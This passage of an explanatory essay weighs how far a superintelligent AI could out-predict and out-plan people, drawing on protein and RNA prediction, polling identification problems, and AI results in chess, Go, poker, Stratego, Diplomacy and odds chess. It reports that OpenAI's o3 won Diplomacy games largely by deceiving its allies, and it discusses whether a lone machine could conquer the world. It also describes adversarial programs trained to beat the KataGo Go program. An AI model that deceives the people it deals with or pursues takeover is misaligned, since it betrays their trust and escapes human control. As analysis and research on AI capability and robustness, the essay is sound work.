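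*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that by the 2024 round, programs predicted the overall fold of every single-protein target correctly. They were much worse at RNA, a different kind of chain molecule. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) found that almost all predictions for the 42 RNA targets were poor unless a similar structure was already known, and that neural networks did no better than older methods. They think the more likely reason is that laboratories have worked out far fewer structures for RNA than for proteins, which leaves the networks less to learn from, though RNA may also be a harder problem. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* also advises caution with proteins that have no known relatives.

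### When rich data barely helped

Neither experts nor machines predicted well in the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran in 2017 and reported on in 2020. They used a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth, and gave 160 teams of researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years until the child was nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept the rest for testing.

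The organisers scored predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family and 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Many teams used sophisticated machine learning, but the best entries were only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables.

There are two possible explanations. The teams may have learned badly from the data, since about 2,100 families is a tiny sample for finding patterns among nearly 13,000 variables. Or the variables may have left out whatever made the difference, such as a helpful teacher or an illness at the wrong time. The teams all tended to make poor predictions for the same families, which suggests missing information. But they all learned from the same small sample, so they could have made the same mistakes.

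Only the missing information counts as irreducible error. For any forecasting method, the average squared error splits into two parts:

total error = irreducible error + average squared gap between the forecast and the best possible forecast

Better reasoning can improve a forecast only up to the limit set by the data. Suppose that 70% of children with the same recorded background will finish school. The best forecast for each of them is 70%, which gives a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 (lower is better). An uninformed forecast of 50% would score 0.25, so perfect reasoning about these records improves the score by only 0.04.

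Suppose an interviewer asks one more question and learns that half of the children have a teacher who takes an interest in them. Of these, 90% will finish school, compared with 50% of the others. The best forecasts now score 0.09 for the children with such a teacher and 0.25 for the rest. The average is 0.17, so the extra question improved the score by as much as perfect reasoning did.

The Challenge can't show how much of its error was irreducible, because nobody knows how accurate the best possible forecast would have been. The limit is clearer in protein prediction, where scores for single proteins hardly rose between 2022 and 2024, although a new version of AlphaFold had come out. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions already match the laboratory results as closely as experimental error allows. A superintelligence would probably score about the same.

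### Questions that more data can't answer

Irreducible error limits forecasts about individuals, but a forecaster with enough cases can still learn the averages. Sometimes even the averages can't be learned. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses what economists call identification problems, which are gaps in what data can reveal that don't shrink with more data of the same kind.

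Suppose a pollster contacts 1,000 people and 600 answer, of whom 300 support a proposal. The other 400 might all oppose it, in which case support is 30%, or they might all favour it, in which case support is 70%. If the pollster contacts a million people and gets the same response rate, 300,000 will say yes and 400,000 will say nothing, so the range will still be 30% to 70%. In general, if a fraction r of people respond and a fraction a of those say yes, true support lies between

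ra and ra + (1 − r)

The width of the range is 1 − r, the share of people who didn't answer, regardless of sample size. Only a different kind of data or an added assumption can narrow the range.

| What the pollster adds | True support |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30–70% |
| A thousand times as many calls, with the same response rate | 30–70% |
| Home visits that get answers from half of the silent people, 40% of them yes | 38–58% |
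| An assumption that silent people differ from the others by at most 10 points | 46–54% |
| An assumption that silent people are just like the others | 50% |

Real polls are much worse than this example. In May 2024, 54.4% of the people who answered one American poll supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those contacted had answered. Dominitz and Manski calculate that, from the answers alone, his support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do. Stronger assumptions make the result more precise but less credible.

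The EchoNext researchers faced the same problem when they ran their program on nearly 85,000 patients without telling the patients' doctors. It flagged about 7,500 as high-risk. Over the next year, 55% of these had an ultrasound, and nearly three-quarters of those turned out to have structural heart disease. So at least 41% of the flagged patients had it, and the true figure could be as high as 86%, because nobody scanned the other 45%. Columbia DBMI estimates that scanning them too might have found about 2,000 more cases, but this assumes that the disease was as common in patients whose doctors hadn't ordered a scan, who may well have been healthier.

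Strategists face this problem whenever they ask what would have happened if they had acted differently. For example, if a navy's commanders attacked in 40% of their encounters with the enemy and won 75% of those attacks, then always attacking would have won them between 30% and 90% of all encounters. The records can't narrow this range, because they don't show how the battles that the commanders declined would have gone. Commanders probably attack when they expect to win, so the 75% success rate is likely to be a poor guide to the other encounters.

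Knowing more about each case doesn't necessarily help. Wages are economists' standard example. If two people look identical in the records and only one has a job, that person may have received a better offer. Their wage then overstates what the other could earn, and more details about both may not correct this. Dominitz and Manski worry that people with very large datasets will assume the problem has gone away.

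Experiments can solve this problem. If the commanders had tossed a coin before each encounter to decide whether to attack, the encounters in which they attacked would have been similar, on average, to those in which they didn't, and the results could have been compared. Few admirals would agree to that, but technology companies routinely show different versions of a page to randomly chosen users. An AI that talked to millions of people could test its methods of persuasion in the same way, but not its plans for a war, so it would likely learn much faster about persuasion.

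### Whether a better reasoner could fill the gaps

Dominitz and Manski doubt that the present kind of AI will do better than people at choosing assumptions. They regard intelligence as the ability to draw up a realistic list of the ways the world might be, using everything one has good reason to believe and not leaving out possibilities merely because they are inconvenient. In the published machine learning work they looked at, researchers mostly filled gaps in their data with artificial values or assumed that the missing cases resembled the others. They found none who reported a range instead.

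This is good evidence about researchers' habits, but weaker evidence about what a very capable AI would do if asked to choose the assumptions itself. Dominitz and Manski don't report a test in which AI systems and economists tried to choose them. Judging which assumptions are believable is also a skill, and people differ in it. Dominitz and Manski accept that AI may one day find an approach nobody can now imagine, though they firmly believe that the current path won't lead there.

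A machine could make some assumptions more believable by checking them against history. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters might follow up with people who didn't respond and compare old polls with election results, to learn how much people who don't respond usually differ from those who do. One study they discuss covers 4,221 state-level polls. A machine could examine all of these and many more, but it would still have to assume that the next election will resemble earlier ones.

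A superintelligent AI could also think of better sources of data. Tax records, for example, can show the incomes of people who refused to report them in a survey. Finding such a source takes intelligence, but the AI would also need access to it, which a government or a rival may not give.

Planners can sometimes make a decision without the missing answers. If a proposal needs only 25% support to reach the ballot, knowing that support is between 30% and 70% is enough to show that it will get there. An identification problem also gives people no advantage over a machine, since they can't see the missing answers either.

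### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, a story on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that people greatly underestimate how much a better mind could learn from very little data. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a code that carries one bit a second, and after about six weeks people have received a single picture of some four million bits. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the third, physicists have worked out a good part of the physics of another universe, which has five dimensions of space.

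From this he concludes that, in our own universe, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite. Three is the smallest number of frames that can show acceleration, because two positions give a speed and a third shows whether the speed has changed.

Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what data can reveal. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. Twenty bits can therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. But a small picture contains millions of bits, so people fall far short of this limit. He complains that people who hear of a limit assume it must be close.

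A computational physicist replied that most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. Under Newton's law, all masses attract one another, but the attraction between two apples is too weak for a camera to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, starting from rest with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre. A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. The camera does show both apples accelerating downwards together. Newton's law can explain that motion only if there is an enormous mass out of sight, and the footage would look the same if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship.

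Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder. The oddity in Mercury's orbit that Einstein explained amounts to about a hundredth of a degree per century, and astronomers found it with telescopes and long records. The physicist also tricked readers by asking them to study one picture of an apple and another of grass, and to think how a superintelligence might derive general relativity from them. Both pictures were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

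Yudkowsky said that the machine would consider general relativity, not that it would know the theory was true, so the reply doesn't refute his claim as worded. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it, so a powerful enough mind might think of the theory after three frames, or after none. But a planner has to know which of its hypotheses is right before it can rely on one, and the frames don't provide enough information to tell. This is an identification problem, so more frames of the same apple wouldn't help.

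The retinal photographs and AlphaFold are good evidence for Yudkowsky's broader point that people leave much of the information in their data unused. A real AI would also start with far more data than three frames, including the published results of centuries of experiments. Even the people in the story eventually get the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments in them than the aliens had.

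### Improving predictions by thought alone

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asks how far a machine could improve its predictions by changing only itself. He starts from Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability the machine gave the hypothesis before it saw the data. P(D|H) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how likely they were overall. Benthall finds four ways to do better:

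- calculate the answer more accurately, which must stop when the calculation is perfect
- calculate it faster, which must stop at the limit of the hardware
- start with a better prior, which no amount of intelligence can provide, because anything the machine has learned counts as data
- get better data, which means dealing with the outside world

A machine that only rewrote its own program would therefore run out of improvements. Benthall concludes that people who worry about superintelligence should worry instead about who can collect and store data.

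Sotala's point that the limits to prediction may be a long way off applies here too. AlphaFold cut the error in protein prediction by about two-thirds, mostly through a better method. Using Bayes's rule also requires having the right hypothesis on the list already, and people often fail to put it there. General relativity wasn't on anyone's list until Einstein had spent years thinking about it. Benthall doesn't call the argument decisive, and he leaves open how hard it would be for a machine to get more data, which depends on its surroundings.

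He also warns that a correct calculation can make predictions worse if the data come from a biased sample. In a conflict, an opponent can bias the data deliberately. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main invasion would come near Calais. A better analyst might have noticed that some of the reports contradicted each other, but one who had no reason to doubt the sources would have grown more confident of the wrong answer with every report.

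## Results from games against human champions

Games avoid most of these problems with data. Both sides know the rules, nobody can fake the result, and a program can create as many records as it needs by playing itself. Machines have also won their clearest victories over the best human strategists in games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In 2016 AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

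### How a program teaches itself

Deep Blue judged chess positions with formulas that people had written, but nobody managed to write a good one for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, explains that because Go is so subtle, programs had to learn to judge positions, at first from records of human games, as AlphaGo did, and later by playing themselves. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero (2017) began with only the rules and random moves.

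AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two estimates. One is a probability for each legal move, which reflects how promising the move looks. The other is a number for the likely result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It follows an imaginary line of play from the current position, preferring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has hardly tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move along the line. After repeating this hundreds of times, it usually plays the move it has examined most often.

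Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. In a search of 800 lines, the first move keeps running into a strong reply, so only 200 lines go through it, while 560 go through the second move and 40 through the third. The search has changed the shares to 25%, 70% and 5%. After the game, training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ πᵢ ln pᵢ

Here z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, πᵢ is the search's share for move i, and pᵢ is the network's probability for that move. A small extra term keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large. If the network estimated 0.2 and the program won (z = 1), the first part is 0.8², or 0.64. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's shares. The next time a similar position comes up, the network will give the second move a higher probability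 from the start, and the search can use its 800 lines to look beyond it.

### Judgement against search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating its practice games. In a 100-game match between the two, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. With ideal pruning, that difference in speed would let a program look nearly four moves further ahead, but AlphaZero compensated by choosing better which lines to examine. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it won 90 games out of 100 and lost eight against the champion program Elmo, which also examined nearly 900 times as many positions a second.

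Comparing the programs by the number of positions they searched is a little unfair to Stockfish, because each of AlphaZero's evaluations took far more arithmetic and ran on chips designed for it. Stockfish also had only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions, and both programs had to spend exactly a minute on every move. But in a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, under conditions much closer to those of real tournaments, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. Its better judgement also made speed more valuable, since Silver and colleagues found that it gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

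AlphaZero never played a human champion in these tests, but the Go results give some idea of how much better than a champion it is possible to play. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol lost all 100 of its games against a later version, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero then beat AlphaGo Zero 60 games to 40. The best human players were still far from perfect play, even though people had studied Go for well over two thousand years.

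Learning of this kind can fail at games that look simple. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes research on nim, in which players take counters from heaps. The research found that learning patterns wasn't enough to master the game, probably because positions that look alike can have opposite results. For example, the player to move can force a win from heaps of 3, 5 and 7, but not from heaps of 3, 5 and 6.

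### Hidden cards and hidden pieces

In poker, unlike chess, the best move depends on the opponent's hidden cards and on what the opponent believes about the player's own cards, so a player has to bluff at the right rate. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100, either with the best hand or with nothing. The opponent can call, risking $100 to win $200. If one in three of these bets is a bluff, the opponent breaks even on average by calling. If half are bluffs, the opponent can call every time and gain an average of $50 per call.

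Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals in 2017 over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets at the start). The match had to be long because luck has a large effect on each hand. If results typically vary by ten big blinds from hand to hand, the average over 100 hands is uncertain by about one big blind, far more than Libratus's advantage. Over 120,000 hands, the uncertainty falls to about 0.03 big blinds.

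In 2019, Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, extended the result to six-player poker, where the minimax theorem doesn't guarantee a safe strategy. It won about 0.05 big blinds a hand over 10,000 hands against professionals.

Stratego is a board wargame in which each side has 40 pieces and can't see the ranks of the opponent's pieces. The opponent can start with any of more than 10³³ arrangements, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026), compared with 1,225 possible pairs of cards at the start of a two-player poker hand.

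DeepMind's DeepNash avoided this problem by not searching. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how it learned an approximate equilibrium strategy from self-play and then chose its moves directly. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash ranked in the all-time top three among human experts on Gravon, the largest Stratego website.

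Researchers at four American universities built Ataraxos, a Stratego program that searches through possible moves during play. One of its neural networks estimates where the opponent's pieces are, and the program tests its options against the likelier arrangements. In July 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, who won one of them. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) notes that the match lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to study the program for weaknesses between games. Ataraxos also won 39 of 41 games against leading players at the world championship.

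| | DeepNash (2022) | Ataraxos (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Estimated cost of training | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Searches before moving | No | Yes |
| Human opponents | Players on Gravon | Pim Niemeijer |
| Result | Won 42 of 50 | Won 15, drew 4, lost 1 |

If a draw counts as half a win, DeepNash and Ataraxos had almost the same success rate, at 84% and 85%. But DeepNash played strong players on a website, while Ataraxos beat Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history. If Niemeijer had been its equal, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 matches. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built Ataraxos, consider that earlier efforts had never reached the level of the top humans (*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time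 Search*, 2025). DeepNash's figures for games come from The Decoder, Ataraxos's practice total from Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), and the costs from Infobae.

Ataraxos had about a thirtieth as much practice as DeepNash, so the improvement came from better methods. It also beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a faster version with fewer pieces. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, another hidden-information game. In 2022, an AI beat world champions at bridge, but only in a version without the bidding, the stage when partners use a limited code to tell each other about their cards.

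### Taking away the machine's speed

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in matches announced in January 2019. They were playing StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game in which players build an economy and command an army at the same time. Critics objected that AlphaStar sometimes gave orders in battle faster and more precisely than any person could, so its wins may have come from speed rather than better planning. DeepMind then limited a later version to 22 actions in any five seconds. That version reached the game's Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of players. It was a strong strategist at human speed, but it hadn't been shown to be better than the best human.

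In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions at the five-a-side battle game Dota 2, by two games to nil. The public then played over 7,000 games against it, and it won 99.4% of them, counting games that the humans abandoned. Its reactions were close to a person's. It took 217 milliseconds on average to respond to an event, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts typical human visual reaction time at about 250 milliseconds. It differed from human players in strategy, fighting in large groups when ahead, avoiding fights when behind, and readily using scarce abilities that people tend to save. But it received the state of the game as numbers, without having to look around a screen, and it played with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

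A newer result, from the game Generals.io, separates speed from strategy more cleanly. Each player has a base, called a general, hidden on a grid. Players gather troops, spread across the map and try to capture the other general. They can see only their own squares and those next to them, plus each side's total troops and land. Each player gets one move every half second, so a machine can't win by making more moves. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, ran their program on a laptop at this pace in public games for two months.

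The program came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever. Against another player, one of the two highest-rated humans, it won 32 and lost 18. That result is weaker evidence, because an equal player would do at least that well about 3% of the time. The program still had an advantage in attention, because it could examine everything visible every half second, while a person has to concentrate on one part of the map.

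Part of the program's skill seems to be working out what it can't see. Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 patches and studied one component of the network that appeared to track the enemy general. After the armies met but before the program had seen the general, that component focused on the correct patch 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. In one game, its focus narrowed although nothing new had come into view. This may be because an enemy based nearby would already have attacked.

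The program lost 40 of 346 games to people with ratings below 80, but only one of 36 to the two strongest earlier programs, because of a connection failure. Bad luck with the map is unlikely to explain the difference, since it should have led to losses against both kinds of opponent. Some of the low-rated accounts may have belonged to good players, because the site's ratings start low and rise as players play more games. People may also have tried something that the other programs never did.

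### Making deals

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate in private and then all reveal their orders at once, and they don't have to keep their promises.

Self-play is much less reliable in a game like this, where players must cooperate, because cooperation depends on shared customs. A program that learns a good equilibrium strategy for two-player poker by playing itself can expect to roughly break even or better against any opponent. But copies of a program that all learned to drive on the left would collide with drivers who keep to the right. Meta's Cicero (2022) therefore learned partly from records of human games. It predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation so far, and chose its own orders. A language model then wrote messages to fit that plan, and filters removed those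 that made no sense or revealed too much.

In 40 online games of Diplomacy, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. According to Clubic, its creator described it as human-level but did not claim that it had clearly surpassed the best specialists. In 2025 the media company Every had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy against one another. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, often by deceiving its allies. No people took part, so the experiment couldn't show whether experienced human players would have believed it.

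### Games that nobody has practised

Engineers designed Deep Blue specifically for chess, and most later programs trained heavily on the game they would play. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, can attempt a game they have never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of small games that the designers tried to make unlike any existing game. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at least six levels. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying actions at random scores badly.

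In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Astra's high score depended on a set-up that preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next, as well as the notes it chose to write for itself. In the standard set-up, which keeps only the notes, its best score was 62.7%. OpenAI had found that discarding the private reasoning was one of the things that stopped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from learning as it played. People remember why they made their last move, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison with humans.

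This comparison measured Astra against members of the public, not champions. ARC Prize recruited about 500 of them without selecting for skill at puzzles, and its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that each person saw a game only once. When the designers say that humans can solve every game, they mean that at least two people beat each one. The games also follow fixed rules and have no opponent who learns. Astra's results are good evidence that a general-purpose model can quickly understand an unfamiliar situation and plan within it, but they don't establish how well it would play poker or Diplomacy against an expert.

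A general-purpose model may not need to play well itself if it can write or use programs that do. In a version of the test that allowed it to run code, Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and model the patrols, then checked their predictions against what happened. A model that can do this could also use an existing program for chess, such as Stockfish, or train a new one for a game that has none.

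### Why war is harder to practise

*This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) suggests that a system like Ataraxos could help people with military manoeuvres, business negotiations and cybersecurity. For those uses, it would need some substitute for the practice that made Ataraxos good at Stratego. A person playing ten games a day would take about 45,000 years to play as many games as Ataraxos did in training, and 1.5 million years to match DeepNash. The Generals.io program in Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* trained for 260 billion time steps, which would take thousands of years of continuous play at the game's normal pace.

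Practice takes so little computing time because programmers can write all of a game's rules into a simulator. Straka and colleagues' simulator plays about eight months of Generals.io every second on one chip. When they replayed 10,000 real games in it, it matched the official game on every square at every turn. Nobody could build a simulator of war that accurate, because nobody knows exactly what makes an army surrender or an ally change sides. A program that practised in an inaccurate simulator might learn to win by exploiting its errors.

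Self-play also needs a clear result often enough to learn from. Straka and colleagues couldn't start training with the two generals at their normal distance, because players making random moves almost never captured one. They began with the generals only two to six squares apart and increased the distance in five stages. A government can't practise for a major war by fighting thousands of tiny ones, and its own advisers may disagree afterwards about whether it won. The planning horizon is also different. The program's practice games averaged about 730 turns, or six minutes at normal speed, while a plan to build a navy takes decades.

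Opponents outside games can also change the rules. A chess player can't bring in a third army or invent a new piece mid-game, and a program that has only ever evaluated legal moves won't prepare for an opponent who does. General-purpose models should cope better, since their training covers far more than one game, but the matches against champions didn't test this.

Nearly all of these games gave both sides equal resources, or a random start that favoured neither. Countries and companies rarely start out equal, and a commander with three times as many troops may beat a much better planner.

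## Handicap matches and exploitable weaknesses

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that starting conditions often matter more than intelligence. He says even a casual chess player would beat a machine a hundred times smarter than people at every kind of problem they solve, if the machine had only its king and pawns. He thinks great human players would probably win consistently at StarCraft if the machine started 30 seconds late, because it could think faster than they do but couldn't build faster. He also argues that as games get more complex, intelligence often matters less, while numbers, positions and resources matter more. He compares a lone machine trying to conquer the world to a StarCraft player who starts with one drone on a map that human bases already cover.

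Hoel must be right that some positions are lost however skilled the player is. But his argument also depends on a fairly small handicap being decisive, and he offers no test of the 30-second delay. One reader questioned the single-drone handicap, since people might voluntarily hand over much of their decision-making to AI. Chess offers better evidence, because strong players have long given weaker ones "odds" by starting without some of their pieces.

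### How much a chess program can give away

The blogger titotal, a casual player rated about 1,100, played handicap games against Stockfish in 2023 for *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. With Stockfish missing a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. But Stockfish is designed for normal chess, and programs trained to play at odds have since done much better against far stronger opponents.

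The best of these are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing itself, as AlphaZero did. In the table, "3 + 2" means the human had three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. A draw counts as half a point for each side.

| Date | Leela started without | Opponent | Human's time | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | A knight | David Navara | Mostly 3 + 2 | 3–7 |
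| Autumn 2024 | A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 + 10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | A knight | Awonder Liang | 3 + 2 | 8–2 |
| December 2024 | A knight | Awonder Liang | Slower games | 1.5–2.5 |
| January 2025 | A knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 + 30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | A knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 + 2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| 2025 | A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 9.5–4.5 |
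| November 2025 | A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 + 30 | 22–9 |

All the named opponents are grandmasters, and Caruana was ranked second in the world when he played. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains the reversal between Navara's match and Liang's. The two men had almost the same rating, but Navara faced an ordinary version of Leela set to assume a weaker opponent, while Liang faced a network trained for odds. The score of the unofficial Lenderman match comes from *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024). Scores for the other grandmasters come from two TalkChess forum threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Father, 2025). Nakamura moved first in eight of his fourteen games at rook odds, which made the handicap slightly larger.

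Leela has done well without its queen, though only in very fast games. When each side had one minute for the whole game, it won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 against players rated above 3,000 on the website Lichess, where ratings are well above official ones. Nakamura drew a match on similar terms.

### What thinking time is worth

People do much better with more time. Benjamin's rating was about 200 points below Liang's, yet he narrowly beat Leela with an hour for each game. Leela spent only a second or two on each move, so nearly all the thinking time was his.

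Chess ratings give a rough measure of the effect. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is 76% for a 200-point advantage, 91% for 400 points and 97% for 600. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the programs, compares results at rook odds. In blitz (3 + 2), Leela played like someone rated 2,909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. In Jerusalem, where its opponents had 90 minutes, it played like someone rated 2,321. Kaufman puts the difference at about 600 points, so a player who could break even in slow games would score about 3% in blitz.

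Some of that gap probably arose because the Jerusalem players had an average rating of only 2,166. Leela tends to underperform against weaker players because it allows early draws, which they are happy to take. Against the titled players there, its performance rating was 2,417, which would cut the gap to about 490 points.

Even one extra second per move helps humans against a handicapped engine. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over 30 games when it gave up its queen in exchange for one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that nobody came close at three minutes a game, so he added a second for each move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games, and only one player, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra seconds added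 more than a third to a player's three minutes.

The chess programmer Christopher Whittington, posting as chrisw (2026) in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that fast games prove little because people easily overlook things. Kaufman agreed that Leela's performance would fall by several hundred points in long games. The objection is fair for queen odds but much weaker for rook odds. The Jerusalem players had 90 minutes and were playing for prize money, but they lost 18 games and won only five. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by comparing each move with Stockfish's choices.

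Kaufman now estimates that in slow games, rook odds would be fair for a player rated about 2,400 and knight odds for one rated about 2,600, the level of a strong grandmaster. He values the missing knight at about three pawns, the rook at four and the queen at eight.

These results contradict part of Hoel's argument. A player who starts a rook down is in a no-win position if the opponent plays perfectly, but Leela won most of its games from there because its opponents made mistakes. Complexity didn't make skill matter less either, since Leela won by keeping positions so complicated that people eventually missed something. But a large enough handicap still decides the game, and a lone machine facing all of humanity would start much further behind than a player without a queen. Chess also has a fixed set of pieces, so it can't show how quickly a better planner could acquire the resources it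 lacks.

### Why assuming perfect replies is a mistake

Suppose a program is a queen down and has two possible moves. After the first, almost any sensible reply keeps the human winning, though the game will last another fifty moves. After the second, one surprising reply wins at once, but every other reply lets the program win back the queen. A program that assumes perfect replies will choose the first move because it loses more slowly. But if people find the surprising reply only 70% of the time, the second move gives the program a 30% chance of winning back the queen.

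Ordinary tree search has this fault, and searching longer can make it worse. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a way around it. The program examines the opponent's possible replies as usual, but after a set number of visits it freezes the share of visits each reply has received. Suppose three replies have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a deeper search then finds that the third ruins the program's plan. An ordinary search would concentrate on that reply and probably drop the plan. Joshi's version still gives the reply a 10% chance of being played, while it keeps improving its own moves.

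Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Win rate with ordinary search | Win rate with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the program played worse when it searched beyond a certain depth, because this kind of search assumes the opponent looks equally far ahead. Joshi's method raised the Leela programs' ratings against people online by about 150 points, enough to turn an even score into about 70%.

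Leela's network for knight odds also benefited from training in games against a program that imitated strong human players. The resulting style looks unusual. An article on Lichess describes Leela retreating a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange, and choosing pawn structures that people rarely see. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in odds games, finding the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means sacrificing a few more pawns.

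A strategist in a weak position can therefore gain more from knowing what mistakes opponents tend to make than from looking further ahead. That knowledge is harder to get in war, because there are far fewer records of wars than of chess games. According to Lunar's TalkChess post, which quotes Kaufman, Leela assumes a fixed level of skill for each handicap and ignores both the clock and the person it is playing. A machine that studied each opponent might do better.

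The approach also works only if the opponent has no help. Anyone who secretly used Stockfish could turn an extra rook into a win almost every time, which is why Kaufman worries about cheating, especially in long games. Humans with both a large material advantage and computer help would therefore be much harder to beat than the grandmasters in these matches.

### How amateurs' tricks beat a superhuman Go program

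A much weaker player can also win by knowing where a stronger one goes wrong. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing itself and is far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. This attacker repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

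The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo moved without searching ahead. The researchers blocked this tactic with a simple rule and trained another attacker, which found a more serious weakness.

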